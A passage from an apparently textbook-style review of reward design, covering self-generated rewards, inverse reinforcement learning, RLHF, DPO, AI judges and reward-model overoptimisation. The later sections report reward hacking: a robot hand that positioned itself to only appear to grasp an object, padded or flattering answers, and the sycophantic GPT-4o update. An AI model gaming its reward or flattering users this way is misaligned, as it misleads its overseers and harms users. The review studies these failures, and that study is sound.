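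But their evidence covers only the early part of training. They followed one model for 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked no earlier than step 400. Even within those 20 steps, rewards based on correct answers raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while rewards based on votes raised it only to 77.2%. The errors from successive updates also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

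The comparison also leaves out questions on which every sampled answer was wrong, because rewards based on the correct answer produce no update there. Majority vote can still produce an update on these questions, and it always reinforces a wrong answer. A hard training set contains many such questions, which may be why Shafayat and colleagues saw an earlier collapse on DAPO than on easier problems.

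The two analyses fit together if the errors change during training. At first, wrong votes differ between questions and largely cancel, so the model learns whatever its correct votes have in common. But a habit such as answering 0 produces the same error on every question, so once that answer starts to win votes, each win makes it more likely on other questions too. Nobody has yet confirmed this by measuring the errors over the course of a collapse.

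### Gains from random rewards

A rise in test scores doesn't prove that the reward contained any information about correctness. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training on random rewards and 29.1 points after training on correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the newer AIME 2025 test.

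On average, random rewards shouldn't push the model in any direction. One proposed explanation for the gains is GRPO's limit on how much an update can change a probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. This could favour what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math-7B includes reasoning in computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds instead that the limit mainly lowers the model's entropy. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this line of work considers the limit's effect on direction too small to explain the gains, and attributes them to the strength of the model.

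Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems during training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random rewards, and quickly collapsed with inverted rewards.

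Memorised test questions can't be the only cause if random rewards also help other models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards, using random tokens in place of questions. The result depended strongly on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The paper's explanation is that the instruction can still bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

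The question remains open, partly because these studies used different models, instructions and limits. But the results weaken any claim that a self-generated reward works if the claim is based on Qwen models and old mathematics tests. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the gain depended on the self-generated reward.

### Delaying the collapse, or checking the answer

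Shafayat and colleagues tested three ways to avoid the collapse. The simplest was to stop training before it happened, and correct answers to 1% of the DAPO questions were enough to find a good stopping point. They also took all the votes once, from the starting model, and kept those labels fixed. A model that answers 0 to every question then earns almost no reward, and training stayed stable with similar scores. Finally, they trained only on the one-third of questions with the strongest agreement, which delayed the collapse through three passes over the data.

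Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, taken from the starting model's votes, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced a much weaker version of the correct update. A developer who uses fixed labels for stability may therefore have to accept slower learning.

Several methods try to improve the votes. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote keeps only the winning answer and discards all other information about the spread of answers. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and also penalises answers that are probably wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a narrow vote as a sign that another set of samples might have produced a different winner. None of these three changes helps when the model gives the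 same wrong answer confidently and consistently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

He and colleagues also favour checks that don't depend on the model's confidence. They tested one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions can be hard to find but are easy to check, such as (8 − 2) × 4 = 24. The model wrote a solution, then judged in a separate step whether it was correct, and that verdict was the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around training step 200, as the model found wrong solutions that it judged correct, but accuracy recovered and stayed above 50%. The share of puzzles solved kept rising, and both models they tested did much better than with an entropy reward.

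The check still depends on how well the model follows instructions. Qwen3-1.7B, which has been trained to follow them, improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two wordings of the checking prompt. Its base version learned with only one of them. For Countdown, a short program could evaluate the expression instead, and the model could not learn to make it accept wrong arithmetic.

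## How is a reward fitted to human demonstrations and judgements?

Although a program can check a Countdown solution, no simple program can check whether a robot's backflip looks right or whether a summary has missed the point of a story. For tasks like these, the designer has to infer a reward that accounts for what people did or said.

### Working backwards from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward that a person was trying to maximise, given their policy or recordings of their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) stated the problem formally and showed why it has no single answer.

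Suppose a person steers the robot straight from cell 1 to cell 10 of the corridor. A reward of 1 at the goal explains this behaviour, and so does a penalty of 1 for every step. A reward of zero everywhere also explains it, along with every other possible behaviour, because all policies then have the same return.

Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. They suggested choosing the one that best separates that policy from worse ones. The zero reward is then a poor choice, because every policy scores the same under it.

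However, there may be no reward that clearly separates the demonstrated behaviour from the alternatives. If one taxi driver takes the motorway to the airport and another takes the back streets, no single reward can make each route clearly better than the other. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) say that such cases are common because people behave imperfectly and the computer's description of their situation leaves things out.

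### The maximum-entropy model

Ziebart and colleagues dropped the assumption that people always choose the best route and assumed only that better routes are more likely. They describe each route ζ by a list of counts f(ζ), such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns. The reward for a route is the weighted sum θ · f(ζ), and the probability that a driver takes it is

P(ζ) = e^(θ · f(ζ)) / Z

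where Z is the sum of e^(θ · f) over all possible routes. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the average counts in the recordings. The formula gives the one closest to uniform, so it adds no preferences that the counts don't show.

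To fit the weights, the algorithm moves θ in the direction

average counts in the recordings − average counts that the model predicts

For example, suppose two routes differ only in that one has no left turns and the other has two. Drivers take the route with no left turns 80% of the time, so the recorded average is 0.4 left turns. With a weight of zero, the model predicts that drivers take each route half the time, for an average of 1. The recorded average is 0.6 lower than the prediction, so the weight falls. It settles at −0.69, where each left turn halves a route's probability and the model reproduces the 80:20 split. The zero reward no longer fits all behaviour, because it now predicts a 50:50 split, which doesn't match the recordings.

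The formula applies to whole routes. Some earlier methods applied a similar formula to each turn, which can give different probabilities. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first street. The whole-route model gives each route a probability of one third. The turn-by-turn model divides the probability equally at the first junction, so the separate route gets a half and the other two get a quarter each.

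Ziebart and colleagues tested the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They learned weights for 22 features of the roads and turns, then used only the start and destination to predict the routes of 7,403 trips kept out of training.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
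| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Turn by turn | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The gain over the turn-by-turn model is small but statistically significant. The fastest route already matches most of the distance that drivers travel, so the learned reward mainly adds preferences that speed limits don't capture.

For a road map, an efficient algorithm can compute the predicted counts without listing every route. For a robot arm with continuous movements, Z becomes much harder to compute. Yu and colleagues describe a way round this that trains a reward network R and a policy against each other. For an attempt τ, the system calculates

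D(τ) = p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)),  where p(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z

and q(τ) is the probability that the current policy would produce τ. If p is 0.02 and q is 0.01, D is 0.67, meaning that the attempt is more likely to be a person's than the policy's. Training adjusts R to raise D on human demonstrations and lower it on the policy's attempts, while the policy learns to produce attempts that raise D. At the end, p and q match, so the policy behaves as the maximum-entropy formula says it should. The system estimates Z from samples. A later version, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, makes the comparison for single actions, because training on whole attempts is noisy.

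### What remains undetermined

Even perfect knowledge of a person's policy doesn't determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), study an agent whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's long-run value. They prove that for any choice of numbers v(s), one for each state, the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · (expected v(s′))

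leads to the observed policy π. Here λ sets how random the agent's choices are.

In the corridor, the robot can step left or right in each of nine cells, so there are 18 rewards to find. The policy contains only nine independent numbers, because the probability of going left is 1 minus the probability of going right, which leaves nine values of v free. The free part of the formula, v(s) − γv(s′), is a potential-based shaping term with Φ = −v, so it can't be determined from the policy.

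This ambiguity does no harm if the agent only has to copy the person in the same surroundings, but it matters when the surroundings change. For a person who always walks straight to cell 10, a penalty for every step to the left explains the behaviour as well as a reward at the goal does. If the designer then swaps the start and the goal, an agent trained on the penalty will push against the right-hand wall for ever.

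Cao and colleagues also prove that a second set of observations can determine the reward, up to a constant added to every reward. The agent must have the same reward both times, but either discount the future differently or face an environment in which its actions have sufficiently different effects. The difference makes it possible to separate the reward for being in a place from the value of where that place leads. The proof assumes that the observer knows both policies exactly. If the policies are estimated, the inferred reward can be unreliable when the two environments are too similar.

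### When people act imperfectly

The maximum-entropy model allows only for random mistakes, and mistakes that lose more reward are less likely. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), a simulated agent called Alice sets out for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there, which makes her route inefficient whichever of the two she prefers.

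*Hyperbolic discounting* explains why Alice might set out for a café but stop for doughnuts on the way. Suppose she divides the value of a meal by 1 plus the delay in minutes. With no delay, the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnuts 6. When she sets out, the café is seven minutes away and the doughnut shop five, so the café is worth 1.25 and the doughnuts 1. At the door of the shop, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café, now two minutes away, is worth 3.3. An algorithm that allows for hyperbolic discounting can infer that she planned to eat at the café. If she eats doughnuts every day, an algorithm that allows only for random mistakes will infer that she prefers them.

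Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't learn both people's goals and their weaknesses without further assumptions, however many observations it has. They divide a person's behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward into actions, including any biases. Any reward can then fit any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner.

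Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some of the simplest ones are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and does it.
- The person hates whatever they are doing and always picks the worst option.

A sensible account takes longer to write down because it has to describe the person's real goals and biases. Observing the person in more situations doesn't rule out the absurd accounts, though it can reduce the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues studied.

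The argument about simplicity is partly informal, since the length of a description depends on the programming language. But the first result, that any reward fits the observations when paired with the right planner, has a one-line proof. Every method of this kind therefore relies on an assumption about how people err that can't be inferred from the observations.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions under which a wrong model of human behaviour still leads to the right reward. They also cite experiments in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, though the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. They argue that a perfect model is unattainable because building one would require answering many of the main questions of psychology.

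### Comparing two attempts

Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task. Few people could control the joints of a one-legged robot well enough to make it do a backflip. A picture of the desired result wouldn't help either, because the robot ends up standing as it started. But anyone can see which of two attempts looks more like a backflip.

The usual way to turn such choices into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

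P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)),  where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is another way of writing the formula that *Motif* used to score game messages. It is also the maximum-entropy formula with only two options, so Z has two terms and is easy to compute.

The loss for each comparison is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose the current rewards are r(A) = 3 and r(B) = 2. The difference is 1, so the model gives A a probability of 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the person chooses A and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if they choose B.

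Training changes the rewards to lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to each reward is 1 − P in size. If A is chosen, a step size of 1 adds 0.27 to r(A) and subtracts 0.27 from r(B), which raises the predicted probability of A from 0.73 to 0.82. If B is chosen, each reward moves by 0.73 in the opposite direction, so a less probable choice changes the rewards more.

Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the probability and the loss unchanged, because 103 − 102 is still 1. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point. This is harmless when every attempt has the same length, or when each answer gets a single reward at the end. But the constant matters if an agent receives the reward at every step and can end the episode itself. With an extra 100 per step, the corridor robot would get the most reward by never reaching the goal.

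Doubling the rewards does change the predictions, because it doubles the difference. The difference measures how consistently people choose A, not how much better A is. If 99% of people prefer a text without a spelling mistake, the rewards differ by 4.6. If 60% prefer a far clearer explanation and the rest don't notice the improvement, the rewards differ by only 0.41.

### Teaching a robot to do a backflip

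Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this approach could train neural networks on complex tasks. Their system ran three processes at once:

1. A policy acted in the environment and trained on the predicted reward r̂.
2. The system cut clips of one to two seconds from the policy's recent behaviour and showed them to a person in pairs. The person chose the better clip, called them equal or said that they couldn't be compared.
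3. The reward network trained on all the choices so far. It scored a clip by adding up r̂ over its steps, then compared the two totals with the Bradley–Terry formula.

The researchers modified the basic formula by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability of a choice between 0.05 and 0.95. One careless answer can then add at most about 3 to the loss. They also trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the choices, and averaged their normalised outputs. The system showed people the pairs on which the three networks' predictions differed most.

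The researchers measured success on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on artificial judgements that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 answers did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial answers, they did slightly better. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward is easier to learn from because it also gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as artificial ones to equally efficient, except on the four-legged *Ant*, where they were clearly better. The instructions had asked people to prefer a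 robot that was standing upright, which turned out to be useful reward shaping.

Atari was harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human answers for each of seven games. The agents improved on most of them, but the results varied:

- In *BeamRider* and *Pong*, 3,300 artificial answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the score.
- In *Breakout* and *Space Invaders*, the agents improved a lot but never caught up.
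- In *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers failed to pass the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.
- In *Enduro*, a racing game, human answers led to better results than A3C got from the score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, but people gave it credit for getting closer to the cars ahead.

The results for human answers are rough because each comes from a single run. One of the researchers gave the answers on two of the robot tasks.

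The more important test was on behaviours that had no existing reward. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an *Enduro* agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by eye. The backflip shows the main strength of rewards fitted to human judgements, which can capture an aim that people recognise but can't specify.

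Christiano and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system to see what mattered. When they collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward network had no data on the situations that the agent reached later. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so its rallies went on indefinitely. On the robot tasks, results were much worse when people compared single frames instead of clips, or when the network was trained to predict each clip's true total reward instead of the comparisons. Choosing pairs by disagreement was less useful than these other design choices, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

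The method was also cheap. Training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and 5,000 answers would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Paying a person to score every step was unrealistic, but the learned reward could score every step after people had judged less than 1% of the agent's experience.

### The language-model version

Developers call this approach *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, when they use it to train language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model trained to imitate the post writers' own summaries, then took three steps.

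**Collecting comparisons.** For each post, the researchers gathered summaries from several sources, including the current model, the starting model and the person who wrote the post. Paid labellers chose the better of two summaries at a time, producing 64,832 comparisons. Labellers in an earlier project had liked summaries that the researchers thought were poor, so this team trained its labellers and answered their questions in a chat room. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Because careful people disagree this often, even a perfect reward model couldn't predict every choice.

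**Training the reward model.** The reward model starts as a copy of the summarising model, with a new final layer that outputs one number instead of a probability for each token. It reads the post x and a summary y, and trains on the Bradley–Terry loss

−log sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where y₁ is the summary that the labeller preferred. Because the data leave the zero point open, the researchers afterwards shifted the rewards so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

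**Optimising the policy.** The language model writes summaries and trains with PPO on the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

where π is the model in training and π₀ is the starting model. Averaged over the summaries that the model writes, the last term is the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.05 and a summary has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start. The penalty is 0.05 × log 100 = 0.23, so a summary that the reward model scores at 1 earns 0.77.

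Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from always writing the same kind of summary, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. This similarity guards against overoptimisation, because the reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike its training data.

Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large trained only by imitation. Part of the gain came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the lead that a larger feedback-trained model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had over imitation alone. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

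The models also wrote good summaries of news articles, although they had trained only on Reddit posts, which suggests that the reward model had learned something about summaries in general. Yu and colleagues credit a later system, InstructGPT (2022), with showing how important reinforcement learning is for getting language models to do what people intend.

### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation. With a KL penalty, the best policy π* gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β), the same formula that He and colleagues used to analyse sharpening. Solving it for the reward gives

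r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a question. In the Bradley–Terry formula it acts as a constant added to both rewards, so it cancels. The model π can therefore train directly on the loss

−log sigmoid(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

where y₁ is again the preferred answer. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The difference inside the sigmoid is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, which predicts the person's choice with a probability of only 0.53. To reach 0.73, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That sounds extreme, but a change of about 5% in the probability of each of 200 tokens is enough.

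*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports results at least as good as those of existing RLHF methods, with almost no tuning. It leaves open how well the trained model handles unfamiliar questions compared with one trained using an explicit reward model. In its basic form, DPO also learns only from a fixed set of comparisons. The *Pong* agent trained on a separate reward network, but its endless rallies show what can go wrong when people never judge the behaviour that training produces.

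### AI judges and written criteria

Human comparisons are expensive, and people can't judge every answer while a model trains, so developers often use a language model as the judge. It can choose between two answers in place of a human labeller, as in *Motif*, and the developers then fit a reward model to its choices in the usual way. It can also score answers directly during training. People then influence the reward only through the instructions they give the judge and the data it was trained on.

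An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, while a *generative reward model* writes out its reasoning before it gives a score or picks the better of two answers. For a medical answer, it might write that the diagnosis fits the symptoms but that the answer doesn't mention when to call a doctor. This lets the model work through an answer step by step, and developers can read what it wrote. But the written reasons may not be what determined the score, and writing them takes far more computation than producing one number.

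A *rubric* is a list of criteria for the judge to apply. Rubrics are useful for tasks such as fiction or health advice, where no program can check the answer. Somebody still has to put the standards into words, which is part of the original problem, but the words can be loose. A language model can interpret a criterion such as "the dialogue sounds natural", which would be useless in a reward program.

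In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a model can judge stories better than it can write them. They had Qwen3 models write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

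A model's own judgement might therefore be good enough to train it. But when the researchers trained a model on a judge's scores under a fixed rubric, the stories stopped improving after a few hundred steps, though their scores kept rising. In their method, RcRL, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting model, and it compares answers within a group instead of scoring them one by one. RcRL also adds one criterion to the rubric every 100 steps, so the model can't go on exploiting the same weakness in the judge.

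For each criterion, an answer's reward is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. The newest criterion has half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest equally. With three criteria and a group of eight, suppose an answer beats five of the other seven on the newest criterion, and three and six of them on the older ones. Its reward is

½ × 5/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 6/7 = 0.68

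The table compares the two methods on Qwen3-4B. The win rate is against the untrained model, with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

| Training | FictionBench win rate | LechMazur writing score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.0 |
| Fixed rubric | 57.5% | 80.3 |
| RcRL | 73.9% | 80.9 |

Human readers preferred RcRL's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, so the gain isn't limited to AI judges' ratings. On HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, RcRL improved on the untrained model by 14.6% and did better than the other training methods the researchers tried.

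The evidence that a growing rubric beats a fixed one is less consistent. RcRL leads by 16 points on FictionBench but by only 0.6 on the other writing test. FictionBench ranks stories by comparing them in pairs, as RcRL's judge does during training, which may favour RcRL. The 70.5% figure comes from a comparison with the untrained model, so it doesn't show whether a growing rubric works better than a fixed one.

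## What goes wrong when an agent optimises a reward fitted to human judgements?

When Motwani and colleagues trained a model on a fixed rubric, its scores kept rising after its stories had stopped improving. Rewards fitted to human judgements can fail like this because people judge wrongly, because the reward model is too simple to represent people who disagree with each other, or because training leads the policy to behaviour that nobody has judged.

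### Wrong judgements, disagreement and missing data

A policy trained on human judgements can learn to mislead the people judging it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the system that Christiano and colleagues built, gives an early example. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object, and people compared video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. More comparisons of the same kind would not have helped, because a reward model that predicted them perfectly would still have rewarded this behaviour. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

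Disagreement between people causes problems even when every judgement is honest and well informed. A reward model normally gives an answer the same reward whoever asked the question. Suppose 60% of people prefer a short explanation and 40% a long one. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives short explanations a reward 0.41 higher. If the starting model writes each kind half the time and the KL penalty has β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short explanation by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. It writes short explanations 98% of the time, so the 40% of people who prefer long ones get one only 2% of the time. Christiano and colleagues suggest that inconsistency between contractors may be one reason why their Atari agents sometimes learned less from human answers than from artificial ones. They assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which allows for careless mistakes but not for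 lasting differences in taste.

Missing data caused the endless rallies in *Pong*, where the reward network had learned only from artificial judgements of the agent's early play. The problem is harder for language models because, as Pan and colleagues point out, every sequence of tokens is a different state. As the policy changes, it keeps producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Even a slight rewording can change the score substantially.

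In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) also found reward hacking when they fitted a reward to both kinds of human data. Their agents still did better than imitation alone in seven of nine games.

### Measuring overoptimisation

To find out when optimising a reward model starts to do harm, researchers must measure the true quality of answers at many points during training, which would be very expensive with human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised language models against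 the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the answers.

The gold labels are correct by definition and never contradict one another, so these experiments don't test the effects of wrong or conflicting judgements. They show what happens when the reward model has limited data and is smaller than the model that produces the labels.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimising. In *best-of-n* sampling, they generated n answers from the language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they used PPO to change the language model itself. For both methods, they measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's answers, using a distance d equal to the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000.

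The proxy score kept rising with d, but the gold score rose and then fell. With the starting score set to zero, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a means a faster initial gain, and a larger b means an earlier decline. (The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

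The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd. For reinforcement learning, it is a − b·log d − b. Solving for d gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to zero at d = 5. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score for reinforcement learning peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and returns to zero at d = 12.2.

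Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b for both methods, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. But proxies of every size predicted the gold labels hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from training because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

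Random errors in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still means a higher expected gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers that are unlike the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep scoring ever longer answers higher, even when the extra length no longer improves them.

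### What later studies confirmed and changed

These experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now old, but later work has found the same pattern elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it for RLHF, for DPO and for choosing among finished answers. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the reward implied by its probabilities still drifts away from what people want as the KL divergence grows.

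Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

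The smaller of K and the logarithm sets the limit. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't be very selective, however good its data. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m random answers is roughly σ√(2 log m) above average. More data therefore raises this limit slowly, and a 41% increase requires squaring the number of relevant answers. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

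The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, while a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so for this proxy the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The trend held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they haven't shown that the formula holds when the policy is trained. The formula gives a ceiling that levels off, and doesn't predict how far performance falls beyond the peak.

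Errors in scoring the best answers do more harm than errors in scoring the worst. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) considers a proxy that ranks the worst answers in reverse order. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy reverses everything below 0.2, an answer of quality 0.05 gets a score of 0.15. Any answer above 0.2 still scores higher, so best-of-n picks the best answer as long as at least one has quality above 0.2. A proxy that misjudges the best answers may look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but its win rate collapses as the divergence grows. The paper's method therefore has a language model compare high-scoring answers and add rubric criteria that distinguish them.

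### Length and flattery

Informative answers are often long, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. A policy can then raise its score by padding its answers. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. Length also accounted for about a third of the lead that Stiennon and colleagues measured for a feedback-trained model.

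*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example of a reward model favouring a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem. Sarah washes 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond washes half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. One long, step-by-step answer halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. The reward model ranked it first out of 1,000 answers. For a different question, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th out of 1,000.

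Reward models can also learn to favour other features of style. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), GRPO training on legal questions made answers 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. Of 320 test questions, the model went from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on only 4. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%. The legal result is evidence about proxy rewards generally, not specifically about ones fitted to human judgements.

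Flattery can be harder to correct than length because the judgements themselves may be mistaken. If users honestly give high ratings to answers that agree with them, a reward model that favours such answers is predicting the ratings correctly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A reward based on user ratings contributed to the best-known case of *sycophancy*, researchers' term for model behaviour aimed at pleasing the user. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

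The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

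For example, suppose the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer and the user ratings add 1.5. With weights of 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.2 on the ratings, flattery lowers the combined reward by 0.5 points, but with weights of 0.5 each, it raises the combined reward by 0.25.

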